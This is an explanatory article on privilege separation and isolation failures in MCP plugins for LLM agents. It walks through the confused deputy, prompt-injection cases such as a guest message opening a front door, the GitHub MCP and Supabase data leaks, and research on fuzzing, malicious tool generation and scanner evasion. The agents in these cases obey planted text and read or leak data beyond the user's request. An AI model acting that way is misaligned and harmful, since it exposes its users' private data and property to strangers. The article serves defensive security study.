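# Privilege separation and isolation failures in the plugins of tool-using language model agents

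## Plugins, authority and the idea of separated privileges

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model chooses an action and reads the result, until the task is done. The actions are calls to tools, which are single functions such as read_message or delete_file. Tools come in plugins, which are installable packages or remote services, also called servers, extensions, connectors, apps or skills. The host is the application that runs the model and loads the plugins. Most of the security problems of agents arise because a plugin usually works with the full rights of the person who installed it, while the model that decides when to use it also reads text that strangers wrote.

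Many hosts and plugins communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits when it published the specification of 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### One request, from the user to the plugin and back

Take a home assistant with two plugins, one for messages and one for the lock on the front door. The owner asks it to read out a message that a guest has left. The setting follows one that Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, built for their experiments. The request travels like this:

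1. The owner types it. She holds every right that matters here, over her messages, her files and her lock.
2. The host puts the request into the context, meaning all the text the model reads at one step, together with descriptions of the tools in both plugins. The host runs under the owner's account and keeps the connections to the plugins. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol also makes it responsible for security policy and for the user's consent.
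3. The model reads the context and writes out a proposed call to read_message, with its arguments. The model has no account and no password of its own. But the host acts on what it writes, so in practice it can reach the rights behind every tool in its context.
4. A client sends the call. Clients are small components inside the host, and each one communicates with exactly one plugin server, so the client for messages has no link to the lock.
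5. The plugin server runs the function. If it is a local process, the operating system normally lets it touch whatever the owner's account may touch, unless something confines it. If it is a remote service, it has the access that the owner's token permits.
6. The result returns through the client to the host, which adds it to the context. The guest has no rights in the house beyond leaving a message, and has now written part of what the model reads.
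7. The model reads the result and either answers the owner or proposes another call, with the same reach as in step 3.

One of the protocol's stated design principles is that a server should neither read the whole conversation nor "see into" other servers; the full history stays with the host. This isolates the message plugin from the lock plugin, but it doesn't separate the guest's words from the owner's, because the host gathers material from all its clients into one context.

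The call itself also does not record whose words prompted it. The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification dropped the opening handshake and the session, so each request is now self-describing. The example request in the announcement has fields for the protocol version, the method, the tool's name, the arguments, and the name and version of the client application. A lock plugin that receives a well-formed call to open_front_door cannot determine from these fields whether the owner or the guest is behind it.

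### Least privilege, safe defaults and a program cut in two

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting information on shared machines in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The best known is least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with only the rights the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a right. Under this principle, an assistant that only has to read a message would have no access to a lock tool.

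Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, means that a system refuses access unless it is explicitly granted. This makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to shut out someone who should get in, which people notice quickly, while a mistake in one that forbids access tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which may go unnoticed for a long time in normal use. A host that offers the model every installed tool except those the owner has switched off violates this principle.

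Some programs, though, need strong rights to do their job. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, had to check passwords, sign with the machine's private key and open terminals, so it kept superuser rights throughout every connection. An exploitable bug anywhere in it could give an attacker those rights. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applies privilege separation to this problem, dividing the program into a privileged monitor and an unprivileged worker. The worker handles all the network traffic, under an otherwise unused user identity and with an empty directory as its entire file system. It sends requests for privileged operations to the monitor, which checks each one against a short table of what the login protocol allows at that moment and terminates if the request is not permitted. The worker never receives the private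 key, so it must request signatures from the monitor, and it can request only one before login.

Lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, recommend assuming that an attacker already controls the worker. Security then depends on which requests the monitor will still carry out.

After the division, about 68% of the code, excluding outside libraries, ran without special rights. Provos and colleagues roughly estimated that two thirds of future programming errors would therefore cause no escalation, which assumes that errors are spread fairly evenly across the lines. Their review of real flaws is better evidence, because separation would have contained all five that they discuss, including one in a third-party compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. They changed only about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added some 3,000, and the time for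 an uncompressed login rose slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. The design does not stop a compromised worker from opening local network connections or using up the machine's resources.

(Saltzer and Schroeder's list also contains a "separation of privilege", which is a different idea: a lock that needs two keys, held by different parties.)

The OpenSSH design is hard to apply to agents, with the model as the worker and the host as the monitor. The OpenSSH monitor can check requests against a table because the login protocol fixes in advance which requests are legitimate and in what order. The owner of a home assistant, however, can ask for anything, in any order, in ordinary English, so the host has to work out from her sentence what the model may request.

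### The confused deputy

A second difficulty concerns whose rights a program is using at a given moment. Operating systems commonly give programs ambient authority, meaning rights that apply to any request the program makes, even if the request does not specify where its authority comes from. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong through a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

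Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics about its own use in a file there called STAT, so the staff gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. One user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler held the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

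Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the user's own directory, because writing to other directories is useful. It cannot refuse all files in SYSX, because some users have legitimate access there. Checking for the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. Hardy concludes that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, but no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the rules for opening a file eventually took fourteen logical operators to write down.

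The remedy he came to favour is the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter's right to use the object it names. The compiler would hold one capability for STAT, and the user would name the debugging file by passing the compiler a capability for it. A user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to pass, so the attack could not start.

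In MCP, "capabilities" are features that a client or server declares it supports, not tickets of this kind. Now that sessions are gone, Model Context Protocol recommends that a server that needs to remember something between calls issue a handle, which the model passes back as an argument. The handle faintly resembles a ticket, but whether anybody could forge it depends on how the server generates it. It is also text in the model's context, so it could end up in the arguments of another tool.

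The home assistant is a deputy in Hardy's sense. It has the owner's authority over her messages and lock, and it handles material from a guest who has authority over neither. It is also more exposed than the compiler, because a guest whose text reaches the model may be able to influence which operation runs. The user at Tymshare could supply only a file name, and the program's code determined what happened to the file.

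### Instructions and data in the same text

In a prompt injection, a model treats text in the data it reads as an instruction and follows it. If the guest's message contains a request to open the front door, and the assistant opens it while reading the message aloud, the guest has injected a prompt.

Ordinary programs have ways of preventing the equivalent. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as non-executable and will then never run its contents as code. A language model has no such mark. The owner's request, the tool descriptions and the guest's message all reach it as text in one context, and whether it treats a sentence as an order or as something to report depends on its training and the surrounding words. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, and this helps. But Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in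 *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the resulting guarantee holds only with some probability, which shifts with the input. If a model refuses improper requests 99% of the time, an attacker can search systematically for the remaining 1%. Ji and colleagues tried the front-door attack on SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model to resist injected instructions, by joining a guest's order to a harmless request from the owner. They found that the attack remained highly feasible in practice.

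Better training may well lower the rate further, but it may still not cleanly separate the instructions a model should follow from those it should ignore, because agents are supposed to take instructions from what they read. A tool's documentation has to change the model's behaviour, or the model could not learn to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both. Text on a web page has changed what the agent does, which helps the user. The researchers distinguish this from an attack by where the text comes from and how far it changes the task. Both are hard for the model to establish because it receives everything as text in the same context.

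### When an agent exceeds its task

"More than the task needs" is a vague standard, and Ji and colleagues make it exact. In their model an invocation is either a tool call, written (a, t, args) for an agent a, a tool t and the arguments, or a message from one agent to another. A user's query q starts a round of execution, which moves through states S_0, S_1, and so on up to S_n. In each state every agent a produces a set of invocations, T_a, and the results lead to the next state. The round ends when no agent produces any more. Let T_q be the minimal set of invocations required to fulfil q. Then privilege escalation has occurred if

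∃ S_i, ∃ a, ∃ τ ∈ T_a : τ ∉ T_q

or, in words, if at any point in the round any agent makes an invocation outside the minimal set.

For the home assistant, q is the request to read the guest's message, and T_q contains only the call to read_message for that message. The assistant first makes this permitted call, and the result adds the guest's text to the context. If the assistant then calls open_front_door, it has escalated its privileges, because that call is not in T_q.

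This differs from the usual meaning of privilege escalation, in which a user, on a Unix machine for example, gains the access of another user or of the superuser. Here nobody gains a new right. The owner may open her own door and the assistant works on her behalf, so a check of only whether her account may use the lock would find nothing wrong.

Arguments count as part of an invocation. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to give her daughter access to the door, and says that the daughter's ID is in a recent message. T_q now contains read_message and a call to grant_front_door_access with the daughter's ID. If an attacker's text in the message leads the agent to use another ID, the sequence of tools is still correct, but the call is an escalation. Ji and colleagues used this case to defeat a defence that fixes the order of tool calls in advance. Ordinary network controls can have the same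 weakness. The July 2026 version of MCP copies the method and the tool's name into the headers of each request, so that a gateway can authorise calls without parsing the body. A gateway that reads only those headers can distinguish read_message from open_front_door, but it can't detect a wrong ID, because the ID is in the body.

The weak point of the definition is T_q, which is set by an oracle, an imagined judge who knows exactly what the request requires. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that a real system often does not know the set in advance, and their own defence, SEAgent, works from labels on tools and data instead. Small changes in the wording of a request can change the set. If the owner had said "read the guest's message and deal with it", and the guest had written that he was locked out, opening the door might have been what she wanted. The set also changes during a conversation.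 In another GitLab example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on an issue, which requires write access to one comment box and nothing else, and then asks for a summary of the same issue. The host could erase the context and work out the permissions again, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. It could instead adjust the permissions with untrusted text still in the context, but nobody has a dependable method for doing that.

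The definition is also very strict if read literally. An agent that opens two messages when one would have been enough has escalated its privileges, even if no one attacked it and no harm followed. There may also be several equally short ways to fulfil a request, in which case the minimal set is not unique. Ji and colleagues avoid some of these problems by assuming that agents exceed their task only when hostile input prompts them to. They also assume that the tools come from a trusted source, which leaves malicious plugins outside their analysis.

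Phones and browsers face a milder version of the problem because they isolate apps and sites by default. An Android app generally has a fixed purpose. Its developer picks permissions from a list that the operating system provides, and an analyst can compare these with the app's code. A browser's same-origin policy restricts which page data a script from another site may read, and other rules let the site's owner decide which outside scripts may load. Confused deputies still occur on these platforms. Ji and colleagues cite an Android app that has no location permission but obtains the location through the system's settings app, which does. But a browser can at least identify the address a script came from. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that an agent's host can seldom establish the source of an instruction in the context, and its barriers around that instruction are either missing or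 only probabilistic.

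## What a plugin can do once it is installed

When a host adds a local plugin, it starts another program on the owner's computer. In MCP, the host's configuration holds a command and its arguments. The client runs the command and exchanges messages with the new process through its standard input and output (stdio). The security firm Cantina quotes the code for this from the official TypeScript development kit. The code launches an ordinary child process with a default set of environment variables (named values that programs use for their settings), plus any that the configuration adds. It does not switch to another user account or limit which files and network addresses the process can reach.

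An operating system normally gives a child process the rights of the account that started it. A message plugin on the owner's laptop can therefore open her photographs and tax returns, start other programs, connect to any address the laptop can reach, and read its environment variables, which often include keys for online services. The Model Context Protocol documentation states that client and server may run with equivalent privilege, that the development kit protects neither from the other, and that a malicious server has "arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

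The tool description helps the model decide when to call read_message, but it does not affect these rights because the operating system never uses it. The process behind read_message could delete a file while fetching the guest's message. It could also delete one before the model calls any tool, because its code starts running as soon as the host launches it. Neither deletion would be privilege escalation as Ji and colleagues define it, because the agent would have made no tool call beyond those the request requires.

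Inherited rights also weaken the protocol's principle that a server should not read the whole conversation. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalTool* that a running tool typically receives the user's request and the record of earlier calls only if they are passed as arguments. But agents often store their memory, including summaries of past conversations, in files on the same device, along with private documents and passwords. A local plugin can open those files without sending a request to the host.

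### Who chooses the command

In April 2026 a public dispute began over whether this way of launching plugins is itself a vulnerability. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it a critical, systemic flaw in Anthropic's official development kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. The client runs the configured command even if the program is not a plugin server. The user may see an error, but the command has already run, as OX Security explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

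The researchers came across this in GPT Researcher, an application that let users set up a plugin by supplying a command and arguments. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, any operating-system command they entered ran on the application's server. The researchers first suspected LangChain, the agent framework that GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP code underneath.

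OX Security puts the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 200 open-source projects, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures are weak evidence of how many systems an outsider could take over, because one installation may account for many downloads and many applications give outsiders no access to their configuration. The researchers' tests are better evidence, since they ran commands on six live production platforms. The researchers also made more than 30 disclosures. They list ten affected products with entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, although two share a CVE number, and they mark three of the products as patched.

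Anthropic declined to change the protocol and described the behaviour as expected. According to ITPro, Anthropic told OX Security that this is not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". OX Security also reports that Anthropic considers the launch mechanism a secure default and leaves it to developers to check the input. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters, and again held developers responsible for securing the code.

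The reply is reasonable for a personal computer, where anyone who can edit the owner's configuration can usually run programs under her account already, so the launch mechanism gives them nothing new. It fails when one person supplies the command and another person's machine runs it, as in GPT Researcher. Five other products on the list had a similar weakness in their web interfaces. OX Security's case is strongest for these applications, though the developers of each could also have blocked commands from visitors.

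Commands can also run on a personal computer without the user's permission. OX Security found that a prompt injection in Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, could run commands without any action by the user. It also names Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini-CLI as vulnerable, but says that exploiting them required some user interaction. A Model Context Protocol enhancement proposal describes a related problem with one-click installation, where a client can run an embedded command that the user has not reviewed or approved. Anthropic's argument depends on users deciding whether to give permission, which these users had no chance to do.

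OX Security proposes that the development kits run only commands declared in a manifest, or only those on an approved list. A list of approved program names is weak protection by itself. Upsonic, one of the ten products, had such a list, and the researchers got around it by passing arguments that made permitted package managers run other code. OX Security also recommends that applications adopt a stricter rule and let outside input select only from trusted, preconfigured commands. All of these measures control which plugin starts, but a running plugin has the account's full rights unless a sandbox removes some of them.

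### What plugins use their rights for

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, measured how widely plugins use the rights they inherit. They collected the source code of 2,562 applications in 23 categories from MCP Market, a plugin directory, and removed duplicates and build files. Their software parsed the code, using text patterns where parsing failed, and compared the function calls with a list of security-sensitive ones. It skipped third-party libraries. The researchers sorted the calls into four types of resource and counted the servers that contained each type (the percentages are arithmetic from their counts):

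- **Network**, such as opening a connection or looking up an address: 1,438 servers, or 56%.
- **System**, such as starting another program or running a shell command: 1,237 servers, or 48%.
- **File**, such as opening, reading or writing a file: 613 servers, or 24%.
- **Memory**, such as copying raw memory or loading a native library: 25 servers, or 1%.

A match on this list does not show a flaw. A plugin that fetches weather forecasts has to use the network, and one that manages software projects may have to start other programs. A match also does not show excess privilege, because that would require comparing the call with the plugin's purpose, and the scan covers only the code. Some matches may also be in code that never runs.

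The scan found no file calls in 1,949 of the applications, but any of them that runs as an ordinary local process can still open the user's files. A later update could start opening them, and so could an attacker who finds a bug. Some applications may already do so through a library that the scan skipped. The study therefore measures how often plugins visibly use certain rights, not which rights they hold.

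Li and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that less popular plugins use more dangerous functions and popular ones are more conservative. Their table groups "API calls" by number of GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and the totals fall steadily from plugins with 0 to 10 stars to the most popular group (1,837, 504, 164, 47, 9 and 1). These must be counts of servers, which fall because most servers have few stars. The six totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications, and the columns for the four resource types add up to the numbers of servers listed above. A count of calls also could not total 9 in the group with 10,001 to 50,000 stars, where the table lists 9 network calls, 9 system calls and 8 file calls.

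Dividing each count by the number of servers in its group gives a very different result:

| GitHub stars | Servers | With network calls | With system calls | With file calls |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 59% | 45% | 20% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 47% | 68% | 52% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 68% | 91% | 62% |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 90% |

*Arithmetic from the counts of Li and colleagues; the last row combines their two highest groups.*

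System calls are about twice as common in the group with 1,001 to 10,000 stars as in the least popular group, which is the reverse of the paper's conclusion. File calls also become more common with popularity, while network calls dip in the middle of the popularity range. Popular projects probably contain more code, and a larger program is more likely to contain at least one call of any given type. The published counts do not adjust for code size, so they don't establish that popular plugins are more dangerous.

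The ranking of categories has a similar problem. Li and colleagues single out Developer Tools (626) and API Development (511) as the riskiest, but these are also the largest named categories. System calls appear in 54% of Developer Tools servers and 38% of API Development servers, but in 81% of Security & Testing servers.

The paper then examines three plugins. The first, blog-publisher, manages a blog by running git, a version-control program, on the user's machine. It builds commands from input it has not cleaned, so hostile input could make it run other commands. An attacker could then read source code and credentials in the repository, or change the repository and bypass GitHub's access controls. Li and colleagues call this a privilege escalation risk. The plugin is a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, and its author need not intend harm. The usual fix is to pass each argument to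 git separately, so that no part of it can act as a command, and to reject any argument that does not have the expected form.

The second, twitter-mcp, posts to X, searches it and manages accounts. The researchers describe how a malicious operator could alter a post before publication, add a phishing link or collect data about followers, and they classify this as a misinformation risk. The third, web-research, searches the web and uses OpenAI's services. Its operator could record every query or insert biased or false results, which might then spread to other tools. The plugin also loads its settings from a file that may contain API keys. Li and colleagues label this case data tampering.

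Twitter-mcp and web-research provide weaker evidence than blog-publisher. Both cases assume that the operator is already malicious, and the paper reports no attack against either plugin. A posting or research tool would ordinarily need the functions it points to, such as sending a web request or opening an image. The two cases do show how much a user has to trust the operator. The host requests a post and receives a reply that the post succeeded, and it may have no other way to check what was posted.

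### Flaws in honest plugins

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, October 2026) looked for flaws in real plugins by fuzzing them, which means running them many times on automatically generated inputs, in this case hostile arguments. Fuzzers usually look for crashes, but a file tool can read something outside its folder and still return a normal answer. *ToFu* therefore uses each tool's own description to determine how the tool should behave. If an argument should name a file within a workspace, for example, *ToFu* tries paths that lead out of the workspace and checks whether the tool accepts them.

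The system has 74 checks. GPT-4.1 selects the ones that suit a tool and writes the first inputs, but the system uses fixed rules to decide whether a result counts as a violation. For plugins written in Python, the system also records which files, programs and network addresses the tool uses. For JavaScript plugins, it relies only on the inputs and replies. The team tested each tool for 60 seconds and also ran a 24-hour campaign on 34 servers.

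The researchers started from 13,875 records in a public collection. They kept open-source projects in Python or JavaScript with at least ten stars, and found 1,404 that exposed a tool. Only 482 of these installed properly and listed their tools, and 273 completed at least one call without an error. Most of the plugins that failed at the last stage needed a credential or an outside service, or crashed on startup.

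The system produced 508 reports. Manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws affecting 343 tools in 118 servers. That is 43% of the 273 servers, but the flaws vary greatly in seriousness:

| Type of flaw | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---:|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns hostile text without making it safe to display |
| Path traversal | 64 | An argument leads to a file outside the intended folder |
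| Log injection | 58 | Text in an argument can forge entries in a log |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | The caller makes the plugin's machine contact an address of the caller's choice |
| Data exfiltration | 5 | The tool sends out data it should keep |
| Command injection | 3 | Part of an argument runs as a command |
| Leftover temporary file | 1 | The tool leaves a file behind |

Reflected output and log injection make up 68% of the total. Their harm depends on what later displays the output or reads the log. The path traversals bear more directly on inherited rights, because the operating system already allows the plugin to open those files. Only a check in the tool or a sandbox around it keeps the path argument within the folder.

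Ananto and colleagues trace many of these flaws to tools that rely on the model to send safe arguments. They consider this a mistake because a stranger's text can influence what the model writes. They showed that in six agent frameworks, just asking the model to repeat some text could trigger a tool call, because the framework treated the repeated text as a real call. They recommend that each tool enforce the behavior stated in its description and treat every argument as untrusted.

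Some plugins disturbed the computer running the tests. UltimateCoderMCP deleted files outside its workspace, and obsidian-mcp followed a path out of the notes folder it was meant to use. The plugin tmux-mcp closed terminal sessions it did not own, and DesktopCommanderMCP started processes without limit. The plugins did this because they received bad arguments and had enough rights to act on them, not because anyone had designed them to.

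The 43% rate applies only to plugins that would run without special accounts or services, because the sample contains no others. The study also tests the tools alone, so it does not establish that an attacker could get a model to send each of the hostile arguments, which the researchers treat as a separate question. The count is probably too low for the servers tested, however. Three repeat runs each produced 427 to 436 unreviewed reports, but only 342 reports appeared in all three. Switching on every check for every tool also revealed 13 real flaws that the normal selection had missed, along with many false alarms.

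Deciding what counts as a flaw also requires judging what a tool is for, as it does with Li and colleagues' function calls. VIPER-MCP, another testing system, recorded an exploit when a tool for running AppleScript, a scripting language for Mac computers, ran a script that read a system file. Ananto and colleagues do not count this, because running scripts is the tool's documented function. Partly for this reason, different analysers flag different plugins. CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known weaknesses, flagged 95 of the 273 servers, and 56 of those were among the 118 in *ToFu*.

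### Plugins written to cause harm

A plugin's author can also misuse the inherited rights on purpose. Hu and colleagues point out that malicious plugins differ from much traditional malware, which often has to exploit a bug to get past a security boundary. Here the user installs the plugin because it claims to be useful, and the model calls it in the ordinary course of a task. They describe 13 harmful behaviours, which they group under the three traditional aims of computer security:

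| Aim | Harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the request and tool history to an attacker; saving them in a local file for later theft; sending out stored files; searching for credentials; misusing credentials |
| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an attacker's program |
| Availability | Taking over the processor; taking over the graphics processor; delaying replies; encrypting files |

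To test whether scanners could catch such plugins, the researchers had language models write examples of each behaviour. A separate program ran each candidate and accepted it only if it worked and differed enough from earlier ones. This produced 1,300 standalone malicious tools. The researchers then inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools to make Trojans, which still do their advertised job but also do something harmful. Safety training in the code-writing models did not prevent any of the 13 behaviours. With the commercial models, a working tool cost 1.3 to 3.3 US cents on average.

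The researchers ran six scanners on these tools and on 1,147 repositories of real tools that they presumed to be benign. They also tested a combined scanner that raises an alarm if any of the six does.

| Scanner | Standalone tools missed | Trojans missed | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| VirusTotal | 100% | almost 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
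| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| All six combined | 26% | 8% | 66% |

*Averages worked out from the separate rates that Hu and colleagues give for each behaviour and category of tool. They tested VirusTotal on a sample of the Trojans.*

None of the scanners combines a low miss rate with few false alarms. VirusTotal, which collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, raised no false alarms but missed nearly all the Trojans. Bandit, which looks for insecure patterns in Python code, caught most of the Trojans but also flagged 63% of the benign repositories. Since the Trojans are built from real tools of the same kind, Bandit probably flagged some of them because of their original code. Two of the researchers inspected 200 of the supposedly benign tools that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit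 malicious behaviour, so most of the alarms appear to be false.

Hu and colleagues report 81% accuracy for the combined scanner, the highest in their comparison. This number is misleading because the test contains 7,027 malicious tools and only 1,147 benign repositories, so a scanner that labelled everything malicious would score 86%. Hu and colleagues cite another study that found malicious tools to be rare in practice. In a real plugin directory, a scanner that flags two thirds of benign projects would therefore give reviewers mostly false alarms. Current screening also appears weak. OX Security submitted a harmless test plugin to 11 plugin registries, and 9 accepted it.

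The scanners detected some behaviours better than others. Cisco's scanner missed only 5% of the standalone tools that send data to a remote attacker, but it missed all of those that take over a processor or insert database records. Some of these misses are due to how the researchers built the examples. One group of "malicious" tools adds a row of random values to a small database, and another deletes a single log file. Many legitimate programs contain the same code, so a scanner that flagged all of it would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

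Hu and colleagues suggest that future detectors compare a tool's code with its description. File encryption would be normal in a backup plugin but suspicious in one that reads messages. This comparison could expose a plugin whose code does something its description omits, but a malicious author also writes the description and can make it broad enough to cover the harmful behavior.

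## Credentials, scopes and user approval

An operating-system account gives a plugin no rights on someone else's service. A message plugin that fetches mail from a remote provider also needs a credential, which is data the provider accepts as proof of the requester's identity.

Plugins commonly use four kinds of credential. An API key is a long secret string that gives anyone who presents it the rights attached to it, usually until somebody revokes it. A personal access token works in much the same way but belongs to one user's account, so the provider treats a plugin that presents it as that user. A service account is an identity for a program instead of a person and often has wide rights because the program serves many people. An OAuth access token, issued under a standard for delegating access, usually expires soon and permits only a listed set of operations, called its scope.

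MCP has included OAuth since March 2025. But Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that many of the services behind plugins do not support it, so users still have to supply long-lived API keys, which can be stolen from configuration files. The OAuth rules in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) are optional and cover only plugins reached over HTTP. Local plugins that use stdio are supposed to take credentials from their environment instead.

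*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports a survey by Astrix of more than 5,200 open-source servers. It found that 88% require credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. It also found that 79% of API keys reach the server through environment variables. Astrix offers a tool for protecting such credentials, and its figures count every project equally, whether abandoned or widely used. The 79% also partly reflects the specification, which calls for passing credentials through the environment, at least for local plugins.

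### One OAuth grant

Suppose the owner connects her assistant to a remote plugin that can read and send messages, and she wants it only to read them. Her login and her tokens come from an authorisation server, which the plugin's operator may run or leave to another company. Under the July 2026 specification, the grant goes like this:

1. The client sends the plugin server a request without a token. The server refuses it and replies with the address of its metadata. It should also name the scope that the request needs, here messages:read.
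2. The client uses the metadata to find the authorisation server, and records that server's identifier, known as the issuer.
3. The client obtains a client ID, which identifies the application to the authorisation server.
4. The client opens the owner's browser at the authorisation server. The link contains the scope it wants, a "resource" parameter with the plugin server's address, and a value derived from a secret that the client has just generated.
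5. The owner logs in and approves. This fixes whose account the token will act for. The authorisation server may grant fewer scopes than the client requested, so the scope is also settled here.
6. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with an authorisation code. If the reply names an issuer, the client compares it with the one from step 2.
7. The client exchanges the code for an access token, sending the secret from step 4 and the resource parameter again. Somebody who had stolen only the code would not have the secret. The token is now bound to its audience, meaning the one server that should accept it.
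8. The client attaches the token to every request. The plugin server must check that the token is valid and was issued for it, and it refuses operations outside the scope.

Clients must always send the resource parameter, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the parameter binds the token to the audience in step 7 only when the authorisation server supports the feature.

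A token issued this way identifies a user, a set of operations and a server, but not the task. If the owner later grants messages:send as well, the plugin will accept a call to send a message whether she asked for it or a guest's text prompted it.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that a system should decide on authority at each tool invocation, not once when it issues a credential. They distinguish five layers of principals, meaning parties whose authority matters to a call: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents, and the tool endpoints. They draw one graph of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of content came from. A mailbox appears in both, because the agent needs permission to read it and it contains text from strangers. OAuth covers only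 part of the first graph and does not track where content came from.

### A token broader than the task

Tokens often become too broad during the first connection. If the plugin server refuses a request without naming a scope, the client requests every scope that the server lists as supported. If that list covers everything the server offers, the token will too, unless the user or the authorisation server narrows the request. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback, arguing that a general-purpose client seldom knows enough about a service to choose among its scopes. The same document warns against the usual result, a token with scopes such as "files:*" and "admin:*" that gives anyone who steals it access to unrelated data.

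The recommended alternative starts with a few low-risk scopes. When the agent tries an operation that needs another scope, the server refuses and names the missing scope, and the client requests a new token. The required scope may depend on the operation's arguments, so the server could require one scope to read a public project and another to read a private one. The client is supposed to request the new scope together with all those it requested before, so that it keeps the permissions other operations need. The procedure has no step for dropping a scope when the task that needed it is over, so a long-lived connection can end up with the broad token that the gradual approach was meant to avoid.

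Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how an agent with broad access can leak private data. The researchers set up a GitHub account with one public code repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. They then opened an issue containing a prompt injection on the public repository, as anyone could. When the user asked the agent, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the public repository's open issues, it read the injected issue, fetched information from the private repositories, and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America and a salary.

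No component broke its own access rules. The GitHub server works on the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so it could read the private repositories that the user was entitled to read. Invariant Labs stresses that the flaw is not in the server's code and that GitHub alone cannot fix it by changing the server. In Ji and colleagues' terms, the agent escalated its privileges as soon as it read a private repository, because the request required only the public issues. The demonstration used the researchers' own accounts and a model that newer ones have since replaced. It does not show how often the injection would work.

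A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak even if the model had fully obeyed the injection. Invariant Labs considers such tokens too rigid for agents and instead recommends a rule in its own product that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule compares the repository and owner named in successive calls. It would have blocked the demonstrated attack, but it would also block a legitimate request to copy a fix from one project to another.

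Supabase hosts databases and supports row-level security, a set of database rules that determine which rows each user may read. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes a scenario from General Analysis in which a developer asks the agent in Cursor to list the latest support tickets. The agent connects to the database through a service account, service_role, which bypasses all of these rules. Customers write the tickets, and one contains instructions to the agent. According to Supabase's account of the demonstration, the agent copies private data from the database into a text field that the attacker can see.

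In *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), Supabase denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it says remains "fully enforced", but concedes that the server can run with higher privileges and did so in this case. The rules still apply to ordinary database users, but they did not restrict the agent, which was reading a stranger's text. Supabase also reported no known leaks of customer data through MCP.

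Supabase had already added a read-only mode, a setting that limits the agent to one project, and a way to switch off groups of tools. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from writing the data into the ticket, but not from reading private rows and sending them out through another tool. Supabase still ranks prompt injection as its main concern in that mode. Warnings to ignore embedded commands, placed around query results, reduced the risk but did not remove it. Supabase's main advice is now to keep agents away from production data. This advice suits software development, but not a support team whose agent has to read real tickets. Such a team would need a connection that applies the row-level rules, and Supabase listed one among its planned improvements.

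Least privilege could have limited the damage at any of five levels. The GitHub demonstration serves as the example:

| Level | What it limits | Applied to the GitHub demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the model is offered | Leave out the tool that creates pull requests |
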